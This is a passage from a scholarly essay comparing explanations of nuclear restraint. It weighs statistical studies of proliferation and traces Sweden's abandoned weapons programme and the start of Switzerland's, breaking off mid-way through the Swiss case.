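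The usual explanation for the second group is that American pressure was weak or came too early to be credible. Israel had not received the firm security guarantee it wanted, and it built its bomb in the late 1960s, before Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible. Pakistan faced a stronger India and expected American protection to be temporary. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and made stopping its nuclear programme a lower priority. Coe adds that American inducements failed because Pakistan expected to receive them whether or not it stopped the programme.

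North Korea had little American trade or aid to lose, and its conventional forces could do enough damage in South Korea to discourage an attack. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a flexible idea of strength. North Korea was also poor, its conventional forces were declining, and its Chinese ally was unreliable. If it had failed to build a bomb, those facts could have supported the conclusion that it was too weak and isolated to succeed. Sagan's complaint that realists find the threat after they know the outcome also applies to strength.

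American pressure may also be becoming less effective. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argued that pressure works only if a government believes it can escape punishment by complying. The United States helped overthrow Gaddafi eight years after he gave up his weapons programme, and in 2018 it reimposed sanctions on Iran although Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement. In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024), Miller still expected that Washington could keep Japan and South Korea non-nuclear, because both need its protection. He was more worried about Iran, where American influence depends on economic pressure and a credible promise to end it.

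## How the explanations can be told apart, and what the statistics show

South Korea cancelled its early weapons work in the mid-1970s, when its economy depended on exports and the United States was threatening a major break in economic relations. This fits Solingen's account, because a government whose supporters depend on trade has commercial reasons to avoid a nuclear programme. It also fits Miller's, because the United States can threaten to cut off that trade. A finding that open economies have fewer nuclear programmes than closed ones would therefore support both accounts and could not be used to choose between them.

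One way to separate the coalition's influence from American pressure is to compare states that depend equally on the United States and see whether the outward-looking ones still show more restraint. Solingen, however, holds that foreign pressure works only where domestic politics makes a government receptive to it. On that view, dependence is partly the coalition's own doing, because the coalition opened the economy and courted American investors. The comparison would therefore leave out part of the coalition's influence, but ignoring dependence would attribute to the coalition any restraint that American threats produced.

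Statisticians call the first of these errors post-treatment bias. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, illustrate it with education and earnings. A researcher who compares only people in the same occupation will underestimate how much education raises earnings, because it does so partly by getting people into better-paid occupations.

The most useful cases are states that are either open or dependent on the United States, but not both. Solingen expects restraint from an outward-looking state that trades mostly with countries other than the United States, while Miller has less reason to. These expectations are reversed for an inward-looking state that relies on American aid. Few states that seriously considered a bomb fit either description.

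### Disapproval and punishment

Rublee's social conformity overlaps with coercion in much the same way. A leader who wants the bomb but fears isolation behaves like one who wants it but fears sanctions, and the same governments often threaten both. Identification also overlaps with coercion when the admired state is the United States.

To distinguish conforming leaders from coerced ones, we can ask what they would do if another country replaced every cancelled loan and fuel shipment. A leader who feared only sanctions could resume the programme, whereas one who feared disgrace would still hesitate. Asking what they would do in complete secrecy separates persuaded leaders from the rest, but it doesn't distinguish these two groups, because both would build a secret bomb.

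Nobody is likely to run that experiment. The nearest substitute is to look for leaders who worried in private about criticism from campaigners at home, or from governments that had no trade or aid to withhold. Even a clear finding would not show how much each cause contributed. If Gibbons is right that shared disapproval made sanctions on Iran easier to organise, some of the sanctions' force came from the norm.

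### Four tests

The order of events is the simplest test, because a cause cannot come after its effect. If a new economic team cuts the nuclear budget before any foreign government has made a threat, that favours Solingen's explanation. If the same team has been in office for years and the programme stops within weeks of an American ultimatum, coercion is the better explanation. The test requires a date for the decision, which is often hard to establish.

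The second kind of evidence is what people argued in private, and who made an argument matters as well as its content. A finance minister who wants to stop a programme for economic reasons may tell the generals that it would provoke an attack, because that argument is most likely to persuade them. The minutes would then record a security argument even though the minister's motive was economic.

The third test uses the American sanctions laws, which date from 1976. A state that gave up the bomb earlier cannot have been responding to them. It may still have been responding to American pressure, because officials could threaten an ally without a law, as they did in Bonn in the 1960s and in Seoul in 1975. Early restraint in an open economy doesn't automatically favour Solingen's explanation either, because she thinks states began to lose access to markets and capital over nuclear ambiguity only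 in the 1970s. Earlier restraint would support her if the finance ministry or business groups had opposed the programme because of its domestic cost.

Finally, restraint that rests on pressure should weaken when the pressure does. Taiwan shows how hard this is to judge. Solingen did not think American protection could explain Taiwan's restraint, because the American commitment became doubtful once Washington normalised relations with Beijing and the mutual security treaty lapsed. But Way and Weeks date a renewed Taiwanese exploration of nuclear weapons to 1987–88, when the economy still depended on exports. This fits Solingen's explanation poorly, and is roughly what one would expect if Taiwan's interest in a bomb varied with its confidence in the United States.

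Lasting restraint also does not prove that a government has stopped wanting nuclear weapons, because starting again is expensive once it has closed the laboratories and the specialists have found other work.

The table shows what each position predicts. It separates persuasion from conformity, and security from coercion, because the two explanations in each pair predict different results on some of the tests.

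| Position | What changes shortly before restraint | Who argues for restraint in private, and why | Restraint before the 1976 laws? | If American pressure eases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic coalition | Groups that depend on trade and foreign capital gain power | Economic ministers and exporters, citing cost, credit and markets | Mainly where the programme's domestic cost was the issue | Restraint lasts while the coalition governs |
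| Norms: persuasion | Officials who wanted the option change their minds | Officials who now think the weapon is not worth having | Possible | Restraint lasts |
| Norms: conformity | Disapproval grows at home or abroad | Leaders who still want the bomb but fear disgrace | Possible | Restraint lasts while others still disapprove |
| National identity | A leader who does not combine fear and pride takes office, or one was there all along | The leader, who does not want the bomb | Common | Restraint lasts until an oppositional nationalist takes power |
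| Security | The threat falls, or protection becomes firmer | Military and diplomatic advisers who think a bomb would add to the danger | Common | Restraint lasts unless protection weakens too |
| American coercion | Washington makes a threat, or the state realises that one applies to it | Leaders who would continue but cannot afford the penalty | Only under private threats | Interest in the bomb returns |

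Persuasion and national identity have similar entries in most columns, but Rublee expects individual officials to change their minds, whereas Hymans expects policy to change when a new leader takes over. Solingen also expects policy to follow a change of government. To tell her explanation from his, a historian would need a case in which a new leader changed the country's economic strategy but not its attitude to its rival, or the reverse.

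### Why official records favour security reasons

Two of these tests depend on government papers, which are a biased record of what leaders thought. As Sagan noted, leaders prefer to cite the national interest. Few would tell the cabinet on the record that they were closing a programme to please exporters or starting one to win an election. Defence and foreign ministries also write most of the nuclear files and focus on threats and allies, while a conversation between a party leader and a banker may leave no record.

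American archives add a different bias, because much of what historians know about allied programmes comes from cables in which American diplomats reported their own efforts to stop them. Those diplomats knew more about their own threats and promises than about arguments inside a foreign finance ministry, so their reports probably make American influence look larger than it was.

In *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen infers that the record overstates security motives, and that evidence of domestic motives should therefore carry more weight when it does appear. Some made-up numbers show how far the inference goes. Suppose the papers reveal domestic motives in 20 per cent of the cases where such motives were decisive, and in 5 per cent of the cases where they were not. Finding such evidence multiplies the odds that domestic motives were decisive by

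0.20 / 0.05 = 4

and finding none multiplies the odds by

0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84

Solingen is right that a rare piece of evidence can count for a lot. But failing to find such evidence in an archive still counts slightly against her theory, and the case against it would grow stronger if many archives lacked it.

She also has an answer for cases where the documents are full of security arguments. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) quotes her view that domestic "filters" convert a security problem into different policies. A general's memorandum about a hostile neighbour shows that he saw a threat, but another government facing the same neighbour might have preferred an alliance or a treaty. That is a fair reason to look for domestic causes behind a security argument. But if scholars use it to set aside every security argument they find, no document could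 count against the theory.

### What the statistical studies found

Statistical studies instead cover many countries, with very little detail about each. Their basic unit is the country-year, such as France in 1953. For each country-year, the researcher records whether the country was working on a bomb, along with facts about its economy, government and enemies, and then looks for the facts that correlate with nuclear work.

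Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set with three stages: exploring the option, actively pursuing a weapon, and acquiring one. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country enters a stage in a given year if it has not already done so, and a multinomial logit, which compares the chances of being in different stages. They found that proliferation was strongly linked to the level of economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power guarantee, and low integration in the world economy.

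The last of these fits Solingen's argument, and the second and third fit the security view, so this one study gives some support to both. It does not settle why integration matters, because integrated states also have more to lose from sanctions.

Jo and Gartzke found in 2007 that democracy had a negligible effect on whether states pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, and called claims for the influence of domestic political factors "much exaggerated". Singh and Way had earlier found no clear effect of democracy or democratisation.

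Way and Weeks think these studies compared the wrong groups. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader dominates the army, the ruling party and the appointment of officials. Other dictators have to satisfy a party leadership or a military junta that can remove them. Way and Weeks argue that personalist rulers have stronger motives for a bomb and fewer people able to stop them. Such a ruler often fears a foreign attempt to overthrow him but dares not build a competent army, because its officers might overthrow him. A bomb appeals to him partly because nuclear scientists are less dangerous to him than generals.

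To test this, they used an index of eight questions, such as whether the ruler personally controlled the security forces and whether the ruling party's top committee was a rubber stamp. The index counts Stalin and Mao as personalist but not Khrushchev. The data run from 1946 to 2009, and the basic model covers 188 countries and 7,933 country-years. With Singh and Way's dates for nuclear pursuit, personalist regimes spent 7 per cent of their years pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 2.1 per cent for all other regimes. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7 per cent.

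The gap remains after many changes to the model, including dropping North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya in turn. Other dictatorships do not differ significantly from democracies, which is consistent with Solingen's view that democracy is not the source of restraint. But the result fits several theories about equally well. A personalist ruler can ignore exporters, as Solingen would point out, and can also let the population suffer the effects of sanctions. Way and Weeks add that such rulers are often grandiose, which seems close to the pride Hymans describes.

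*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013) studies leaders directly and links proliferation to whether a leader had once been a rebel. One advantage of this measure over Hymans's coding of speeches is that a leader's past is fixed before any nuclear decision, while a speech may be written to prepare the public for a test.

### From a ratio to a yearly risk

The figures of 7 and 2.1 per cent count every year of pursuit, so they don't measure the chance of starting a programme. A state that works on a bomb for decades without success raises the total every year, and Libya alone contributes more than thirty years under Singh and Way's dates. To deal with this, Way and Weeks ran a second analysis that counts only starts and drops each country once its programme begins.

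In the basic version the hazard ratio is 2.49, which means that in any given year a personalist regime without a programme is about two and a half times as likely to start one as other kinds of regime. The ratios in the other versions range from 2.39 to 3.20.

A ratio means little without the underlying risk, which is small. Singh and Way's dates give 17 starts, and

17 / 7,933 ≈ 0.2 per cent a year

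or one start for roughly every 500 country-years. Multiplying by 2.49 gives about 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. Over ten years the chance of at least one start is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^10 ≈ 2 per cent

for an ordinary regime and about 5 per cent for a personalist one. Both figures are slightly too high, because the average of 0.2 per cent already includes the personalist regimes.

Most of those country-years belong to states that could not have built a bomb. Way and Weeks also ran the analysis without countries whose economies were smaller than Libya's in 1970, which leaves 4,489 country-years. If all 17 starts fall within that sample, the average risk of starting a nuclear programme is about 0.4 per cent a year. Multiplying this by the sample's ratio of 3.04 gives the risk for a personalist regime, which is still only just over 1 per cent a year.

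The estimate is also very uncertain. The standard error for the ratio of 2.49 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 6.7, so personalist rule could make no real difference or could raise the yearly risk from 0.2 to more than 1.3 per cent. The versions with more control variables give higher ratios but also larger standard errors, and all of them are based on only 17 starts, or 15 with Jo and Gartzke's dates.

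### Disputed dates and crude measures

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that researchers rarely check whether their results hold with a different set of start and end dates. The sets of dates in use differ, most of all for the states that matter for explaining renunciation. The table gives some of the dates that Way and Weeks list, including later updates to Singh and Way's data.

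| Country | Singh and Way: exploring | Singh and Way: pursuing | Jo and Gartzke: weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1968–77 | 1978–90 | None |
| Australia | 1956–60 | 1961–73 | None |
| Egypt | 1960–64 | 1965–74 | None |
| South Korea | 1959–69 | 1970–78 | 1972–75 |
| Sweden | 1946–69 | None | 1946–69 |
| Switzerland | 1946–70 | None | None |
| Taiwan | 1987–88 | 1967–77 | 1976 |

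These disagreements are mostly about what counts as a programme. Jo and Gartzke leave out Egypt because it never obtained a reactor large enough to make the plutonium it needed, and Australia because they treat its work in the 1950s as part of a British project. They also leave out Libya, which Singh and Way count for 34 years.

Way and Weeks get similar results with both sets, but the choice matters a great deal for the tests above. If South Korea's programme ended in 1975, it stopped when the United States made its threat. If it lasted until 1978, the threat alone did not end it, and something else has to explain the last three years.

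The measures of causes are no better. Montgomery and Sagan note that the studies leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, and use poor substitutes for factors such as the nonproliferation regime. In their main models, Way and Weeks measure danger by the number of neighbouring states, which makes South Korea, with one land border, look much safer than Brazil. They chose this over a count of past conflicts because personalist rulers start more conflicts, so the count would be partly a result of personalist rule. Their main finding also holds when they use measures of rivalry instead.

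The weak point in testing Solingen's theory is the use of trade openness, usually measured as exports plus imports divided by national income. Solingen and Malnight object that this does not measure who governs. Park Chung-hee adopted his outward-looking strategy in 1964, when South Korea traded very little, and trade grew later as a result. Growing trade can also strengthen its opponents. Solingen and Malnight conclude that researchers have to assess a coalition's strength separately.

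That is a good objection. If openness is a poor measure of coalitions, a study that finds no effect of openness does not refute Solingen's theory, but Singh and Way's finding that integrated economies show more restraint does little to confirm it either.

### Can the models predict anything?

With 17 starts and dozens of possible causes, a researcher can nearly always find some combination that fits the past. A stricter test is to build a model on some of the data and see whether it predicts the rest. The share of correct predictions is not a useful measure here, because a forecaster who always said "no new programme" would be right in 99.8 per cent of country-years. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, observed that most statistical work had aimed to explain proliferation, not predict it. They built a model to compare how well different theories forecast cases left out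 of the data used to fit it.

In *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 variables from earlier studies in three ways. Extreme bounds analysis re-estimates each variable's effect alongside many combinations of the others to see whether that effect persists. Cross-validation tests how well a model predicts cases that were not used to fit it. Random forests split the data repeatedly to find more complicated patterns. According to Solingen and Malnight, who broadly accept Bell's results, no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the published models predicted little better than an extremely simple one.

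Bell does not conclude that the 31 variables are irrelevant. A real cause can fail these checks if it works indirectly or if researchers measure it badly. Solingen and Malnight add that the strength of outward-looking coalitions was not among the 31, so Bell did not test Solingen's theory.

The causes may also have changed over time. Kaplow's list of publications, *Research*, describes a 2024 article in which he built models on one period at a time, tested them on others, and found that the forces behind proliferation have shifted since 1945. If so, an estimate for the whole nuclear age would average different periods and might describe none of them well.

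In other work, Kaplow found that between 1968 and 2010, members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations recently. Rublee could interpret this as a norm weakening. Kaplow interprets it as a bargain in which each state complies only as long as the others do, an explanation a realist could accept. He and Robert Brown also found that states receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. Contact with the agency may teach officials to value restraint, as norm scholars suppose, but it can also give a state some of the skills needed to build a bomb.

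If the causes did change, it would make sense to study the period after the sanctions laws separately, but too few programmes began in that period to distinguish the effects of trade, sanctions and the treaty. By Singh and Way's dates, only five of the 17 programmes began in 1976 or later: those of Argentina, Brazil, North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Hymans concluded that one of these countries, Argentina, had never sought a bomb.

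## Sweden: public opposition, party politics and American influence

Sweden worked on nuclear weapons for more than twenty years, then gave them up and became one of the NPT's most active supporters. The Social Democrat Tage Erlander was prime minister for almost all of that time, from 1946 to 1969, so no change of leader or governing party can explain the reversal. Historians also have more evidence on this case than on most others, because Sweden has declassified many of the files. Its nuclear inspectorate paid the historian Thomas Jonter to review them so that it could show the IAEA that the weapons research had stopped.

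### A weapons option inside the civilian programme

*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) traces Sweden's nuclear programme back to 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima, when the commander-in-chief's representative asked the new National Defence Research Institute (FOA in Swedish) what it knew about the atomic bomb. After Sweden failed to form a defence union with its Scandinavian neighbours, the government saw nuclear weapons as an effective way to protect the country's neutrality, according to *How Sweden almost became a nuclear-armed state* (Habtom, 2022).

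In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran FOA's chemistry department, suggested that Sweden build reactors for energy and get plutonium for weapons as a by-product. This reversed the American order, in which the bomb came first and civil nuclear energy was the by-product. In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi (AE), to develop nuclear energy. In 1949 FOA and AE agreed that FOA would study weapons, while AE would build the reactors and a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel.

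Swedish planners chose a type of reactor that would keep foreign inspectors out. Enriched uranium would have had to come from abroad, probably from the United States, which did not let buyers use it for weapons. But a reactor that uses heavy water to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium, and Sweden had large, low-grade deposits. The planners hoped to buy the heavy water from Norway without inspections. They also considered making it at Ljungaverk in northern Sweden, but never built the factory.

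By November 1955 FOA's researchers thought they could make a bomb that weighed about 100 kilograms and contained 6 kilograms of plutonium. Five years earlier they had estimated that a bomb would need 15 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. An attack aircraft, a missile or a torpedo could carry the lighter weapon. FOA planned for 100 of these tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading force.

Jonter concludes that Sweden had latent capability by 1955, two years earlier than the usual date. Sweden knew how to start a weapons programme by then, but FOA expected the first bomb to take at least six years even if everyone hurried.

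### Erlander puts off the decision

Only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the bomb until 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons. The political parties then had to take positions, as Jonter (2019) describes in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals leaned in favour but had not committed, and the Centre Party had not decided. The governing Social Democrats were divided. Their pacifist wing included the Federation of Social Democratic Women, led by Inga Thorsson.

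Erlander favoured a Swedish bomb at first. He had studied physics, and an old college friend, the physicist Torsten Gustafson, advised him on nuclear matters. When the party board met in February 1956, Erlander asked it to wait. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about how to produce the weapons, and that a Swedish decision to build them would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and probably encourage other countries to build their own. Thorsson announced that her federation would publicly oppose the bomb, and she and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, left the meeting in protest. The board still agreed to postpone the decision until 1958.

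Both sides could accept this because it gave opponents time to campaign and hope for a disarmament agreement, and let supporters carry on with the technical preparations.

In 1958 FOA drew up two programmes for parliament. The "device programme" would develop a weapon, using 395 people and about 120 million kronor up to 1965, and a prototype could be ready in 1966. The "protection programme" would study how Sweden could defend itself against a nuclear attack, using 283 people and about 100 million kronor. In July parliament chose the protection programme. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed with the government that it was too early for a final decision, and even the Conservatives did not insist on one.

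The protection programme was to cost five-sixths as much as the programme to develop a bomb, and FOA's work went beyond protection. In September 1959 it asked AE to investigate how Sweden could produce weapons-grade plutonium. In May 1960 the government banned research intended to provide technical and economic information for manufacturing nuclear weapons, but AE delivered precise figures for a plutonium factory that summer. From the 1962–63 budget year the government left the ban out of its instructions.

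In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson alleged that a small group had deceived the public, and that by 1965 Sweden was only six months from a bomb. A government inquiry led by Olof Forssberg concluded in 1987 that FOA had always kept within the rules. Jonter thinks FOA broke the rules a few times and Larsson exaggerated, and Jonter is probably right. FOA used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in its history, less than an eighth of what it thought one bomb needed, and in 1965 military planners still expected production to begin five and a half years after a decision.

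Swedish scientists worked on the design of a bomb, but parliament never authorised building one. This explains why Singh and Way record only exploration, while Jo and Gartzke record a weapons programme.

### How the opponents worked

Thorsson's federation was part of the governing party, so Erlander could not dismiss it as he might have an outside protest group. His diary records the pressure he felt, and Jonter thinks the issue could have split the party. Erlander began to doubt the case for a bomb in 1957 but kept this even from other Social Democratic leaders. By staying out of the argument, he left Thorsson free to organise meetings around the country. Trade unions, churches and temperance societies also publicly opposed the bomb.

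In 1958, twenty-one well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that led to a national campaign, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. The campaign sent prominent academics and cultural figures to give talks and join debates. It barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, so that supporters of the bomb could not present it as pro-Soviet. Between 1954 and 1959, Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the nuclear weapons issue.

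Public opinion changed dramatically:

| Year | For a Swedish bomb | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1965 | 17% | 69% | 14% |

Opposition rose by 33 points. Support fell by 23 points and the share of unsure respondents by 10, so most of the net change came from people who stopped supporting the bomb.

The polls cannot show how much of this change the campaigners caused. The Berlin and Cuban crises and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere all came between the two polls. In 1961 the government also sent every citizen a leaflet describing the light, heat and wind of a nuclear explosion and the radiation injuries it would cause. The leaflet may have turned some people against nuclear weapons independently of Thorsson's campaigning, although it could as easily have frightened others into wanting a deterrent.

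Swedish diplomacy reinforced the campaign at home. The foreign minister, Östen Undén, had opposed the weapons programme since the early 1950s. Sweden joined the UN Security Council in January 1957 and proposed a pause in nuclear testing that month. In 1961 Undén asked the sociologist and diplomat Alva Myrdal to develop a disarmament programme. Her work produced the Undén plan, which called on states without nuclear weapons to form a voluntary non-nuclear club. Other governments never put the plan into practice, but in 1962 Sweden joined the new disarmament committee in Geneva that later negotiated the NPT.

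*Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025) describes disarmament diplomacy as "an exit" from the weapons plans. Politicians who had supported the bomb could move to a policy that also promised security and used Swedish technical skill, without admitting that the pacifists had been right. Some of the scientists also moved into disarmament work, and by 1965–66 FOA was lending staff to the Swedish delegation in Geneva as advisers.

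Before 1968, the Swedish government worked for a treaty but also wanted to keep the weapons option in case the talks collapsed. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) calls this a double-track policy. Military planners took a similar view. In 1962 an official study group recommended that Sweden stop all its preparations if states agreed on an international ban, and arm itself if they did not.

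### Cheap uranium, American missiles and an imagined umbrella

The United States feared that if a peaceful democracy like Sweden built the bomb, many other countries would follow. By 1960 US policy was firmly against a Swedish weapon, and Sweden depended on the United States for reactor fuel and missiles.

At the end of the 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium for buyers who promised not to use it for weapons. Enriched uranium also suited light-water reactors, whose spent fuel is a less convenient source of weapons material than fuel from heavy-water reactors. This undermined Ljunggren's idea of getting plutonium as a by-product. In 1962 the study group picked AE's planned heavy-water reactor at Marviken as the best source of plutonium. Soon afterwards the defence staff learned that AE would probably fuel it with enriched uranium from the United States, which would give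 American inspectors access. AE could switch to natural uranium later, but that would be slow and expensive, and the defence staff did not think anyone could hide it.

Swedish scientists suspected that the low price was politically motivated. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, a nuclear chemist, raised this with Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning to build nuclear weapons. In 2001 Jonter left open whether the price was a deliberate strategy, but in 2019 he wrote that the United States had lowered it to limit proliferation. Either way, a Swedish bomb now required a dedicated reactor, which the civilian programme would not fund.

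Defence cooperation with the United States also grew in the late 1950s, and Washington eventually let Sweden buy and manufacture American missile systems. Jonter argues that this dependence gave American officials another way to influence Sweden. He does not describe an explicit threat to withhold the missiles, which makes the Swedish case different from South Korea's.

American protection may also have mattered, although Sweden had no treaty that promised it. The US National Security Council decided in 1960 that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be ready to help as part of a NATO or UN response. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. The Swedish military nevertheless seems to have sensed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the US nuclear umbrella covered Sweden. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, calls this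 logic "most astonishing", a fair description given that Sweden was officially neutral. Jonter thinks the belief made it easier for officers and Conservative politicians to drop their support for the bomb.

The armed forces were also losing interest. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, while the air force worried that nuclear weapons would take money from a new fighter aircraft. In Sagan's domestic politics model, military services push for the bomb, but in Sweden the competition for funds weakened their support. Swedish officers also rethought what nuclear weapons were for because the Kennedy administration moved away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with huge nuclear strikes at the start of a war.

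### The programme ends in 1966

In 1965 the military left nuclear weapons out of its request for the next defence plan. The commander-in-chief called the decision a political matter and asked only for research money. His staff still wanted to prepare for a bomb, for example by storing heavy water, so that Sweden could build one quickly if parliament ever approved it. FOA applied for 6 million kronor on this basis. The government offered 3 million in its 1966 budget, only for other kinds of defence research, and parliament agreed.

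Jonter treats this vote as the practical end of the programme, because Sweden could no longer make the preparations needed to build a bomb in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. AE gave up its plan for a plutonium separation plant, although it had already bought the land. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968 and ratified it in 1970.

By signing the treaty, the government therefore formalised a decision it had in effect made two years earlier. Singh and Way, like Jo and Gartzke, date the end of Swedish nuclear work to 1969, but Jonter puts it three years earlier. Cole (1996) argues in *Atomic Bombast* that the renunciation was more of a moratorium than a permanent ban, because Sweden kept the ability to build a bomb. Sweden has since joined NATO, and Juntunen and Rosengren argue in *Naturalising nuclear deterrence* that this requires a major shift in how the country sees itself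 in relation to nuclear weapons.

### What the timing and the private reasons suggest

Sweden in effect made two decisions, which probably had different causes. In 1956 and 1958 it chose not to build a bomb yet, and in 1966 it stopped paying to keep the option open.

The split in Erlander's party is the best explanation for the postponements. He asked for the first one four years before the National Security Council paper, to prevent an open conflict he could already see coming. Sweden had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1956, so American views may have had some influence, but the cheap uranium and the firm policy against a Swedish bomb came later. Erlander's diary also strengthens this explanation, because private worries about party unity are the kind of evidence Solingen thinks should carry extra weight.

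Timing helps much less in explaining the 1966 decision. By then 69 per cent of the public opposed the bomb, AE was turning to American fuel, the armed services had other priorities, and many officers thought that the United States would protect Sweden. Any of these could have made a minister reluctant to spend 6 million kronor on preparations.

The most direct evidence of Erlander's own reasons comes from 1961, when he told Undén that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce both national and international security. Erlander had wanted the bomb and changed his mind in office, which resembles what Rublee calls persuasion. The change fits Hymans's theory less well, because he expects a leader's attitude to the bomb to come from a stable idea of the nation. But Paul's security theory also predicts that the bomb would make a state more vulnerable if acquiring it provoked a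 stronger neighbour. Erlander may also have been telling Undén what he wanted to hear, since Undén was the cabinet's leading opponent of the bomb.

Debs and Monteiro attribute Sweden's renunciation to easing tensions and the expectation of American help. That explanation fits 1966 much better than it fits Erlander's doubts about the bomb, which began in 1957 and had hardened by 1961, the year the Berlin Wall went up. If the level of danger had driven his views, his support for the bomb should have grown in those years.

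Cole gives more weight to strategy and money than Jonter does. The Soviet Union warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a "neutral" nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders concluded that a bomb would make their country a more likely target in a war between the blocs. Cole also argues that Sweden could not afford nuclear weapons, strong conventional forces and a welfare state all at once.

The argument about cost is weaker than it sounds. In 1962 the study group estimated that 100 weapons, with the aircraft or missiles to carry them, would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor. That was about 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden built them between 1965 and 1975, and 2.7 per cent if it took fifteen years. The group wanted the weapons and may have underestimated the cost, but the true figure would have to be far higher for the bomb to threaten the welfare state. Cost probably mattered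 more inside the armed forces, where each service could see which of its own projects might lose funding.

Jonter and Cole both think domestic politics was important, but they emphasise different parts of it. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skilful management. Cole thinks that years of official talk about peace and disarmament helped create an anti-nuclear public, whose opposition later made leaders afraid of the political consequences of building a bomb. That fear resembles Rublee's social conformity, except that the disapproval came from Swedish voters instead of foreign governments.

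Rublee's third route, identification, does not fit the Swedish government well. The United States and many of its NATO allies opposed the Undén plan, so Sweden was not simply following an admired power. The officers who revised their ideas after Kennedy changed American strategy are a better example, although they still wanted to keep the option of acquiring nuclear weapons.

The international norm probably does not explain Sweden's early restraint, because it was still weak in 1956. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, lists stronger nonproliferation norms among the reasons for the final decision, which is plausible for the mid-1960s. But Sweden helped to strengthen those norms rather than simply learning them from others. Its diplomats pushed for the NPT to include a commitment to disarmament, which became Article VI.

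Sweden made its decision too early for Solingen's theory to apply, and the same party governed throughout. Still, the cheap American uranium was an early case of the mechanism she describes. AE wanted affordable fuel, and the United States sold it only for peaceful use, so the civilian company's interests began to conflict with the weapons plans. Jonter does not report that exporters or bankers lobbied against the bomb.

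### Did delay cause restraint?

Erlander's delay was not obviously a policy of restraint when he proposed it. Supporters accepted it partly because they expected to lose very little time, since FOA would keep working in the meantime.

In 1958 Swedish researchers thought a prototype could be ready in 1966, but by 1962 delays in the civilian programme had pushed the first weapon back to 1972. Sweden then switched to American fuel, which meant it would have to build a reactor just for the bomb. Each year of delay made it more expensive to approve the bomb, even for people who had not changed their minds.

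If parliament had voted for the bomb in 1958, Sweden might still have given it up. No weapon would have existed before 1966, and by 1965 opponents outnumbered supporters by four to one. But by then the country would probably have been building a plutonium reactor and a separation plant, and hundreds of people would have been working on the weapons programme. Solingen and Walker give reasons to think such programmes become harder to end as they grow.

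Delay does not always lead to restraint. India argued about the bomb for a decade and then tested one in 1974. In Sweden, delay gave Thorsson, the churches and Undén time to change public opinion, and the United States time to make the civilian route to a bomb unattractive. Public opinion may have been enough to stop Sweden from building the weapon, but it is less clear that it would have ended the option to build one. If American uranium had stayed expensive, AE would probably have gone on building heavy-water reactors, and Sweden might have kept that option at little extra cost, even though the bomb was unpopular.

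## Switzerland: two referendums and a changing idea of neutrality

Swiss opponents of the bomb lost two national votes, in 1962 and 1963, but the government renounced nuclear weapons anyway. In Sweden, opponents won over the public before the government renounced the bomb. The countries were otherwise much alike. Both were neutral and had good physicists, and senior officers in both took an interest in the bomb within days of Hiroshima.

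### A declaration and its limits

*Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*, by the government historian Jurg Stussi-Lauterburg (1996), describes the programme from internal files. A commission began studying nuclear energy in 1945, and the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, formally appointed it in June 1946. The military minister, Karl Kobelt, told Parliament that the government was not planning nuclear weapons. Stussi-Lauterburg calls this statement a "rather liberal interpretation" of the commission's secret instructions, and thinks that admitting the military purpose would have brought irresistible pressure from abroad.

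The effort seems to have slowed by the mid-1950s, then picked up after Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956. In March 1957 the chief of the general staff convened a secret commission on acquiring nuclear weapons. On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council declared that the army "must be given the most effective weapons" to protect Swiss independence and neutrality, and that these included nuclear weapons.

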